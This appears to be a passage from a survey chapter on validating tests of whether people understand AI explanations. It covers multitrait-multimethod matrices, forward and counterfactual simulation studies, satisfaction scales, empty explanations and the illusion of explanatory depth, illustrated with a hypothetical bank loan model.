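Evidence on the external question comes largely from correlations. But scores on two tests of understanding may correlate because both tests measure understanding, or just because both are multiple-choice and some people are good at multiple-choice tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to tell these explanations apart. It uses convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different qualities. A tester measures at least two qualities by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

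Campbell and Fiske took one of their examples from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When classmates rated each other, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. A word-association test was supposed to measure the same traits, but its courtesy score correlated at only 0.13 with the classmates' ratings of courtesy. Together, the two figures suggest that the ratings mostly recorded whether classmates thought well of a child overall, so the 0.74 is weak evidence that courteous children are honest.

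The loan officers could take four tests. Two would measure understanding of the model, by having officers predict its decisions and by interviewing them about how it works. The other two would measure general knowledge of lending, by having officers predict what an experienced human lender decided and by interviewing them about credit risk. These correlations are invented:

| | Model, by prediction | Lending, by prediction | Model, by interview |
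|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, by prediction | 0.65 | | |
| Model, by interview | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Lending, by interview | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, two measures of the same quality should correlate clearly above zero, and here the two measures of understanding the model correlate at 0.30. Second, that correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither quality nor method, and it narrowly is, since those are 0.25 and 0.20. Third, it should be higher than the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method. The matrix fails this requirement badly, because the two prediction tests correlate at 0.65 although they measure different qualities. Fourth, the qualities should be related in a similar pattern whichever method is used, which takes at least three qualities to check properly.

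The full matrix suggests that prediction scores depend heavily on something both prediction tests share, perhaps skill at spotting patterns or willingness to make an effort. A researcher who saw only the 0.30 correlation might miss this and report that her prediction test agrees with interviews. Campbell and Fiske found that matrices like this one were typical of research on differences between people. Adding officers' ratings of their own understanding as a third method would show whether those ratings agree with either of the other two.

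Correlations can also give a rough idea of how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, then tentatively at least 36 per cent does reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity would therefore lie between 36 and 84 per cent. This range is wide, but it is more informative about what the test measures than a statistically significant difference between groups, which Cronbach and Meehl did not think was enough to validate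 a test.

Most experiments on explanations compare group averages rather than correlating individuals' scores, but the same reasoning applies. If an explanation improves understanding of the loan model, the group that saw it should do better both at predicting the model's decisions and in the interview, but not at predicting the decisions of an unrelated model that nobody explained to them. If it also does better there, the explanation may simply have made people pay more attention.

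### What the theorists dispute

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this framework as too complicated. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A table of correlations can't establish either condition. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects people's answers.

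Tests of explanations may not meet their first condition. If understanding is a set of six abilities that don't always go together, as Speith and colleagues suggest, there may be no single quantity that increases when someone understands a model better, and so nothing for an overall score to measure. Knowing the postcode rule is a more promising attribute to test. People either know it or they don't, and knowing it changes their answers on applications that a tester can identify in advance. On this view, researchers would do better to test for knowledge of particular facts than for understanding in general.

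Shepard agrees that testers need a theory of how people arrive at their answers. But she argues that the definition only works if the attribute accounts for all the differences in scores, which never happens in practice. Scores on an intelligence test, for example, may also depend on whether people have practised similar questions, a familiar cause of score inflation in schools. As worded, the definition seems to allow for other causes. But Newton notes in *The importance of ideas* that a test could then be valid and still be useless for measuring anything, a conclusion that Borsboom and colleagues accept. If knowing the postcode rule changed one answer in fifty and lucky guesses changed ten, the test would be valid for knowledge of the rule, but the bank couldn't use the scores to find out who knew it. Studying causes is therefore a good guide to research, but testers still need to ask how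 much a score reflects the construct.

Theorists also dispute whether validity should cover the consequences of using a test. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), argues that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. He would keep the word for the meaning of scores and have testers justify their uses separately. This makes some sense, because evidence that a test measures understanding doesn't establish whether a bank is right to base promotions on it.

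Shepard replies that testers can't settle what a score means without knowing its use, since the use determines which questions belong in the test and which people should take it. Her position is less sweeping than critics sometimes suggest, as she doesn't count the cost of a test as part of its validity. For Messick, whether a bad outcome counts against validity depends on its cause. If officers pass a test with no postcode cases and then give applicants false reasons, the harm comes from construct underrepresentation and counts against the validity of the scores. If a sound test shows that some officers don't understand the model and they lose their posts, the problem lies in the bank's policy rather than in the measurement. With that limit, it seems reasonable to include consequences in validity, because they can expose a gap that nobody noticed when writing the test.

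Shepard does blame Messick for some of the confusion. Messick summarized his theory in a table whose columns were the interpretation and use of scores and whose rows were justification by evidence and by consequences. He put construct validity in all four cells to show that they belonged together. Shepard agrees with his ideas but calls the table a mistake because its labels encouraged readers to separate what he wanted to unite. Cizek's proposal, for example, separates interpretation from use.

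The field's main handbook has since adopted Shepard's view of consequences. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Educational Measurement, Fifth Edition*, came out in December 2025 and is free to download. Marion wrote its validity chapter with Suzanne Lane, and he said in 2022 that they would argue for treating consequences as central and ending the debate. The second edition of *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory* (2025) still discusses open problems about measurement, causation and meaning. Marion himself criticized modern theory because neither the professional standards nor most of the leading theorists explain how to weigh different pieces of evidence against each other. If the bank's officers gave consistent answers a week apart but failed every postcode case, both facts would matter under the theory, but it doesn't specify how many postcode cases an officer must get right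 before she can oversee the model.

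## Tests that ask people to predict the AI

Suppose the bank tests its officers on fifty applications. If it draws them at random, about two will be postcode cases, but if it picks them by hand, it could include twenty. An officer who knows only the income rule would score about 90 per cent on the random set and no more than 60 per cent on the hand-picked one. Anyone who builds a prediction test has to decide how to select the cases, what people see while they predict, and what to compare the scores with.

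### What people see and how testers score it

In a forward simulation of the loan model, a participant first studies some applications, the model's decisions on them, and explanations of those decisions. Then she gets a new application, say from someone who earns £34,000 and owes £20,000, and predicts whether the model will approve it. The tester hides the model's decision, usually until the test is over, because feedback would let the participant keep learning during the test.

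Testers differ on whether to show an explanation during the test. A participant who sees an attribution chart for the new application can try to work out the decision from it, while one who doesn't has to rely on what she learned about the model earlier. Predicting a decision from a chart has little use in itself, since at work the chart would arrive with the decision. But someone who can't work out the decision from the chart probably can't learn much else from it.

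In their comparison of rules and weights, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had people predict the AI's output twice in each of ten forward trials, first without the explanation and then with it, before showing them the output. The researchers hid the output that the explanation itself implied, so that people had to read the rest of it. Comparing the two predictions shows how much an explanation helps in that trial. The first predictions aren't a true no-explanation baseline, because by the fifth trial people had already seen four explanations and could use what they had learned from them.

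In a counterfactual simulation, the participant might learn that the model rejected an applicant who earns £24,000 and owes £2,000, then have to predict its decision if he earned £31,000. She also sees an explanation, but only of the original decision. An attribution chart with a long income bar suggests that a raise might help, but doesn't show how large it would have to be. A counterfactual explanation that gives the required income would almost reveal the answer, a problem known as label leakage.

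| Test | What people see | What the tester hides | What a correct prediction takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation without the explanation | A new application | The decision and any explanation of it | Applying what earlier cases taught |
| Forward simulation with the explanation | A new application and an explanation of the decision on it | The decision | Working out the decision from the explanation |
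| Counterfactual simulation | An old application with its decision and explanation, and a changed version | The decision on the changed version | Judging whether the change matters to the model |

Raw accuracy depends heavily on how easy the model is to guess. A second lender's model might approve 94 per cent of applications. People who had seen no explanation would soon learn to answer "approve" every time and score 94 per cent, and people who had seen an explanation might score 95. With the first bank's model, people who saw an explanation scored only 90 per cent, but the baseline was 70. Ranking the explanations by raw accuracy would wrongly put the second lender's first, although it added one point and the first bank's added twenty.

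Some researchers divide the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement. If A₁ is accuracy with the explanation and A₀ is the baseline, this gives (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀), the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation corrected. That share is 67 per cent for the first lender and 17 per cent for the second. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports both the gain and this share for language models that explained their own answers, with other language models making the predictions. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the errors.

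A gain over the baseline can come from learning about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language-model simulator predict how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading the step-by-step reasoning that one of them, Llama, wrote for one question made the simulator 24.0 points better at predicting Llama's answer to another question on the same passage. The same reasoning made it 18.2 points better, on average, at predicting the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. Similarly, an explanation that taught officers ordinary lending practice would help them predict almost any bank's model.

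The scoring rule also matters when the AI has many possible outputs. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues) tested 69 people on an AI that plays an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Participants predicted 17 of its moves after seeing one of two versions of its explanations. The researchers scored each prediction by subtracting the value the AI gave to the predicted move from the value it gave to its own move, rather than marking the prediction right or wrong. If the AI rates its own move at 40, a person who predicts a move rated 38 loses 2 points, and one who predicts a move rated −10 loses 50.

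People's results differed visibly between the explanations on only one of the 17 moves under right-or-wrong marking, but on six under the graded score. Hamid and colleagues traced these differences to a list of the AI's five best moves, which only one version included. On three of the six moves, the game was continuing much as before, so an earlier list was still a good guide. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people who had seen the list often chose moves that were out of date. The version with the list would therefore have done better in a test made up only of steady stretches of play and worse in one made up only of sudden turns.

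### Early experiments

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, people saw an explanation of the same case they had to predict. This can make the test trivial, because some explanations include the output or something close to it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four precautions that earlier studies had not used together. They tested people on cases other than the ones explained, measured a baseline on the same test cases, and made people answer every question. They also chose the test cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which meant nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

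The study tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates, using one AI that judged film reviews and another that classified people's incomes. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the AI's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them.

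One method explained each output by pointing to a similar known case, or prototype. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6) in the counterfactual test but lowered it by 2.6 points (margin of error 9.6) in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case in question. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The gain in the counterfactual test was the only clear one among ten combinations of method and test, and even if none of the explanations had any effect, there would be roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one result this clear.

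Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. But by the second round the students had also studied the examples twice and seen the test cases before, and either could have helped. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. The income model was wrong about 17 per cent of the time in ordinary use, so the test gave its mistakes about three times their usual weight.

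In one of the larger studies that followed, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. They found that how much a method helped varied widely between scenarios, and that the methods' faithfulness scores had no clear link to people's accuracy. However, Baer and colleagues point out that the methods' heatmaps also differed in complexity and appearance, so a more faithful heatmap might have been harder to read.

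### An experiment that varied only faithfulness

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own data, AI and heatmaps. Each case was a wandering line of 200 points. At a random place on the line, they added either a peak or a valley 30 points wide. Each line had other peaks and valleys of about the same size, which hid the added one. The simulated AI put lines with an added peak in Class A and lines with an added valley in Class B.

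A heatmap highlighted part of the line. In the fully faithful version, the highlight covered the added peak or valley. In the other versions, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that stretch. The colours and smoothness stayed the same, so participants could not see that a heatmap was less accurate.

The 200 participants all had university degrees. Each saw heatmaps of only one level of faithfulness, in both the twenty training trials and the twenty test trials. Each set had equal numbers of trials from each class, so guessing would average .50. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

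| Faithfulness of the heatmap | People | Mean test accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with the 70 and 55 per cent heatmaps than with fully faithful ones. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues ruled out a loss of ten points or more between 70 and 55 per cent, and they suggest that faithfulness matters only down to some threshold. The case for a threshold is weak, because people with 70 per cent heatmaps were already within five points of guessing and could not have lost another ten without doing worse than chance.

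With fully faithful heatmaps, some people scored very well and others hardly beat chance, while nobody scored above .75 with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent faithful. Better heatmaps mostly increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, so a mean of .690 doesn't show that the typical person half understood it.

In the fully faithful group, 23 of the 51 people scored at least .8, or 16 out of 20. Someone guessing would score that high about once in 170 attempts, so nearly all of them must have learned something. But only 12 of the 23 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, such as the general trend of the line, and two named none. If the researchers had counted all 23 as understanding the AI's rule, this would have conflicted with the people's own descriptions in almost half the cases.

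Some of the eleven may have known the rule but described it badly. A line is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and the two people who sorted the descriptions initially agreed on only 86.5 per cent of them. Someone who wrote about a rising trend might have meant the highlighted stretch. But people may also have learned which shapes go with which class without a clear idea of what the AI looks for, and a single written answer isn't enough to tell which happened. Inferring a high score from a correct description was safer in this group, since 12 of the 14 people who named the right pattern scored at least .8.

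Even that link was weaker with 85 per cent heatmaps. Seventeen people named the right pattern, but only eight of them scored at least .8. A person who knows that the AI looks for a peak or a valley can still choose wrongly if the highlight partly covers the neighbouring stretch. For these people, a lower score may reflect the quality of the heatmap rather than a gap in their knowledge.

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. On average across the four groups, none of the ratings correlated with accuracy at more than .24, although they correlated with each other at .65 to .83.

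The design rules out other explanations for high scores. People couldn't use outside knowledge, because the lines meant nothing. They also couldn't tell the class from the heatmap alone, because the highlight was equally likely to fall on a peak or a valley. They had to look at the line beneath it. The researchers had set the AI's rule themselves, so they knew how faithful each heatmap was and didn't have to rely on an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

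The study's biggest gap is that no group saw the lines without heatmaps. If such a group would have averaged .50, the 70 per cent heatmaps helped slightly. If it would have averaged .58, because the added peak is sometimes visible without a heatmap, those heatmaps did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell useless heatmaps from distracting ones.

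The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a participant who learned to sort the lines correctly without thinking about the AI would have scored the same as someone who had worked out how the AI decides. The difference matters a great deal with the loan model, because an officer who relied on knowing which applicants are likely to repay would wrongly expect the model to approve reliable people in the excluded postcodes.

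### Predicting what a language model will say

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so a tester can't list its rules or draw up a neat set of test cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to language models. In one of their examples, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions.

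Their test runs as follows:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that a reader should be able to answer from it.
3. People judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies none.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the implied ones.

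Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the two agree:

precision = (number of questions where h(x′) = f(x′)) / (number of questions with an implied answer)

Here x′ is a changed question, h(x′) is the answer people inferred from the explanation and f(x′) is the answer the model gave. If people can infer answers to six out of ten changed questions and the model gives the same answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent.

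An explanation could be precise but apply to very few questions. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" applies to fewer questions than "people do not eat meat". Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions. They measure similarity in several ways, such as the share of words two questions have in common. They found almost no correlation between generality and precision, so neither measure can replace the other.

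On a set of general-knowledge questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 77 per cent, and those from GPT-4 had a precision of between 81 and 84 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which shows that the measure depends on an explanation's content. This check is lenient, though, because almost any measure should distinguish an explanation of "yes" from an explanation of "no".

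Chen and colleagues did not measure a baseline, but their figures allow a rough guess at one. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the changed questions, someone who knew every correct answer could have predicted about 76 per cent of the models' answers without the explanations. Average precision was about 80 per cent. Most people don't know every answer, so a real baseline would probably be lower, but the explanations may have added less than that score suggests.

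Whether precision measures anyone's understanding is also debatable. People disagreed about what an explanation implied: after reading that a monkey would not outlive a human because of their average lifespans, some thought they could infer the model's answer about turtles and sharks, and others did not. Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by telling people to treat the task as a logic problem and to stick to the explanation wherever it applied. A person who read that all birds can fly had to infer that the model would answer "yes" when asked if penguins can fly, even if she was sure that it would not. Precision is therefore a good measure of whether a model's answers fit its explanations, but a person whose idea of the model is more accurate than the explanation would have to set that idea aside.

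Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer texts. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a news summary but might predict that it will mention the key event. They had a language model split each explanation into points, and people checked which points appeared in a new input and in the AI's output for it. A new input counted only if every relevant point from the explanation applied to it. Precision was the share of points that the output included.

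The method worked much better for news summaries than for medical advice. Of 76 new articles, 74 met the condition, compared with 52 of 90 new medical questions. Precision was .81 to .89 for summaries and .51 to .59 for advice, depending on whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its output. Part of the gap comes from measurement error, because the language model split only 57 per cent of the medical explanations correctly, against 96 per cent for news. The researchers had also told it to explain its summaries in general terms and its medical advice in specific ones, so some of the difference in generality came from their instructions.

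Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models' explanations of their own news summaries are reliable. The study has no baseline, so this conclusion is hard to accept in full. Most readers would expect any summary to include the key event, even without the model's explanation. A fairer test would ask people to list what they expect in a summary before they read the explanation, and count only the points that the explanation adds.

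Their medical example shows how a model can depart from an explanation even when every point in it still applies. Someone asks about chest pain during exercise, and the model suggests a longer warm-up and less intense exercise. The person then asks again, adding that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The symptoms are the same, but the model now attributes them to the supplement. A change of postcode can similarly alter the loan model's decision. A test exposes this only if someone thinks to change that detail.

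### The same explanations with seven kinds of question

To find out how much the choice of question matters, researchers can keep the explanations fixed and vary the questions. This is what Hong and Roth did in an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and paired each with seven changed questions. Three language models wrote one each. The researchers produced the other four by editing the original in set ways:

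- **Reversing a premise:** GPT-4 had said that nobody could replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The new question supposes that someone has altered the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.
- **Adding context:** "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about a large wild tiger.
- **Replacing a key term:** a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car becomes one about a sports car.
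- **Changing a quantity word:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The participants were 28 volunteers, all of them students. They predicted GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them, and they had to choose yes or no even when they were unsure. These are their scores:

| Changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points |
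|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Premise reversed | 36% | 40% | 4 |
| Context added | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% | 2 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. A gain of two percentage points, or about 14 extra correct answers in 700, is weak support for that conclusion. The order of the rounds weakens it further, because people saw the explanations only on their second pass through the questions.

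The kind of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without an explanation, people were right 36 per cent of the time when the researchers had reversed a premise and 82 per cent of the time when they had changed a quantity word. This is probably partly because some changes affect the model's answer more often than others. In the full data, adding context changed the answer 35 per cent of the time and reversing a premise changed it 53 per cent of the time, so anyone who repeated the model's first answer would do better on questions with added context.

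The gains from explanations also differed by kind of question. People scored six points higher with explanations on questions with added context but slightly lower on GPT-3.5's questions, so the conclusion of a study that used only one kind would have depended on which it used. With only 100 human predictions of each kind, however, the margin of error on a gain is roughly eleven points in either direction, too wide to establish the difference firmly. Hong and Roth have much more data from language-model simulators, and there the differences are large. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, the stronger simulator gained one point on questions with added context and 23 on those with a changed quantity word. Part of that gain came from the simulator guessing more often, since the researchers marked "cannot guess" as wrong.

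The participants' written comments help explain why the kind of question matters. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. One person pointed out that GPT-4's answer about buying a Boeing 737 held only "if all conditions align", and did not know what GPT-4 would say under different conditions. Another had read that other jobs are more dangerous than delivering mail, and wrongly assumed that this determined the model's answer about police officers.

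From the point of view of validity theory, this is a problem of sampling from the target. A bank or a user wants to know how well people would predict the model on all the questions that matter to them. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of those questions, and an explanation brings a gain of gₖ on that kind, then the gain on the target is

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Hong and Roth's overall figure gives each of the seven kinds of question equal weight, but there is no reason to think anyone's real questions divide up equally. The average gain is four points across the four edited kinds and slightly below zero across the three sets that language models wrote. Both figures can be right, because they cover different kinds of question. Recruiting more participants would make each gₖ more precise but wouldn't help determine the right weights.

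Hong and Roth suggest that the most informative test uses the kinds of question on which explanations improve scores the most. They are partly right, because a question that everybody already answers correctly can't show whether an explanation helped. But selecting questions for large gains biases the test toward finding that explanations help. It would be safer to select questions using only scores without explanations, dropping those that are far too easy or far too hard.

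Having a language model choose the questions doesn't solve the problem either. Hong and Roth, basing their instructions on Chen and colleagues' method, told the models to write questions whose answers the models could confidently guess from the original answer. This favours questions on which the AI behaves as expected, while a person who oversees an AI may care most about the cases where it doesn't. Checking generality does little to correct this, because generality measures how much the questions differ from each other, not how much of the target they cover. For example, loan applications from ten low earners with different jobs, ages and home towns would be varied, but the income rule would decide all of them.

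Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which questions the language model happens to write. They say that users and developers should decide which questions they care about, and that choice can change the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) focuses on cases where a language model did something unusual or made a mistake in response to an open-ended request. Five language-model simulators predicted how it would respond to changed versions of the request. The explanations that ordinary models gave of their own behaviour did not improve these predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. For a user who wants to know when a model will do something strange, these cases deserve more weight than questions about birds, even if they make up a small part of what the model does.

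## Ratings, written accounts and practical tasks

A prediction test needs a working model, well-chosen cases and a group that sees no explanation. Many researchers instead ask participants whether they understood an explanation, which takes about a minute. Others ask participants to describe the model in their own words or complete a task with it. These designs can measure abilities that prediction tests miss, but their scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to understanding.

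### Satisfaction scales

Researchers who measure subjective understanding often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, according to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements, for example that the explanation seems complete or that they now know how the system works. Its designers, Hoffman and colleagues, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand.

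To build the explanation satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the team wrote nine statements based on qualities of good explanations from the psychological literature. At a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The team dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as a car's cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08).

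Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. It may be a valid measure of satisfaction, although eight people is little evidence. The conclusion doesn't extend to understanding, because nobody tested whether the volunteers who gave high ratings knew how cruise control works. The scale's designers warn in *Measures for explainable AI* that a person can feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is flawed. The ratings become misleading when other researchers report them as evidence that people understood.

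Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) checked their scale more extensively in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*. They collected statements from earlier scales, added some of their own, and kept the 18 that a panel of 13 experts found most relevant. Then 238 people played a student or a welfare applicant, looked through a sample interaction with an AI that explained itself, and rated the interaction. The researchers had deliberately made some interactions worse, for example by giving explanations that didn't fit what the user wanted to know. Good interactions averaged 71 points out of 90 and poor ones 58. When 35 people repeated the ratings four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at .76.

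So the ratings are fairly stable, and they respond to the quality of the interaction. But Wijekoon and colleagues didn't test what anyone had learned, and some of their statements would lower the score of a good explanation of a bad AI. One is that the information showed the AI performs well. Another, which they classify under "learning", is that the experience helped the person to trust the AI. A loan officer who learns from an explanation that the bank's model refuses people because of their postcode should disagree with both, and would give a lower score than a colleague who never found out.

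### What consistent answers show

Designers of scales usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different statements. For M statements,

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s²)

where sᵢ² is the variance of the ratings for statement i and s² is the variance of people's total scores. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the totals spread out and alpha approaches 1. Researchers generally want at least .7. Alpha was .96 for the 18 statements about experience, and .75 when *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the satisfaction scale.

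A high alpha shows that the statements measure something in common, but not what it is. An officer who knows only the income rule may sincerely agree that she knows how the model works, that the explanation was complete and that it had enough detail. Her answers are consistent with each other, but all of them are wrong. Alpha also rises as a scale gets longer. If every pair of statements correlates at .55, alpha is about .79 for three statements and about .96 for eighteen.

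Factor analysis looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality, or factor. Wijekoon and colleagues wanted their scale to cover learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, but a single factor dominated the ratings. They call this factor the quality of the experience, but it could just as well be how much people liked the chatbot. Factor analysis can't distinguish between the two because it uses only the ratings.

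The problem is easier to see when researchers measure several qualities at once. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, 166 people compared written explanations of a fake-review detector with highlighted words, on six scales. Each scale was internally consistent, with alphas from .71 to .88. But the estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was .99, and trust correlated with both at .95 or more. Only mental effort was distinct from the other scales. The researchers point to halo effects, in which a good general impression influences every rating, as seems to have happened when schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The written explanations did better on all six scales, but because five of the scales overlapped so much, this is closer to two findings than to six.

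A halo effect can also make one rating seem to cause another. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on one variable comes through another, suggested that better understanding accounted for some of the extra trust. The analysis would probably have given the same result if both ratings reflected the same good impression.

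### Empty explanations

If satisfaction ratings tracked understanding, people should give low ratings to explanations that contain no information, which psychologists call placebic.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The right answers came from an online calculator, which the researchers presented as an AI agent. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one. A third of the participants saw only that age. Another third also got an uninformative explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The rest got an informative one, such as that this person has a long lifespan and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios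 without explanations.

| Explanation in practice | People | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 63 | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 63 | 2.52 years |

People who had seen informative explanations made clearly smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the agent. The researchers could rule out a difference in satisfaction of more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

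Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings can't distinguish good explanations from empty ones, but only one of their three ratings really supports this. The other two asked how well the practice had prepared people and how much the explanations had helped. People who saw informative explanations rated both slightly higher, and the data could neither establish a difference nor rule one out. The researchers had also expected empty explanations to make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanation would, but they didn't.

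People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −.32). But participants saw their error and bonus payment after each test question and gave their ratings at the end, so they may have been rating their own performance rather than the explanations.

An earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), used chess puzzles. An empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and an informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Again, informative explanations led to better test scores than empty ones, but the ratings did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. They also had only about thirty ratings per group, enough to detect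 only a fairly large difference.

Other results are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite Eiband and colleagues (2019), who found that empty explanations raised trust in a food recommender as much as real ones did. They also cite Nourani and colleagues (2019), whose participants responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. Perhaps a heatmap in the wrong place is easier to notice than a sentence that is true but useless. If so, ratings can help identify visibly bad explanations but are least useful for fluent text, which is what language models produce.

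### How much people think they know

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and first found it with things like bicycles and crossbows. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people who had just studied explanations of an AI that predicts whether borrowers will default.

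The 107 participants saw a table of loan requests with the AI's predictions, first without explanations and then with colours showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They wrote an account of how the AI worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how they had done. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers told them what the ratings meant. A 4, for example, meant understanding the relative importance of the facts.

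| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations raised their ratings of their own understanding. Taking the test barely changed those ratings, but seeing the results lowered them below where they had been before any explanation. In a separate group of 40 people, tested with a researcher present, writing the account alone lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. This group also spent longer on the account, about eleven minutes instead of seven.

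Some of the fall may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than people discovering particular gaps in their knowledge of the AI. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, led people to say they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A disappointing test result could have a similar effect.

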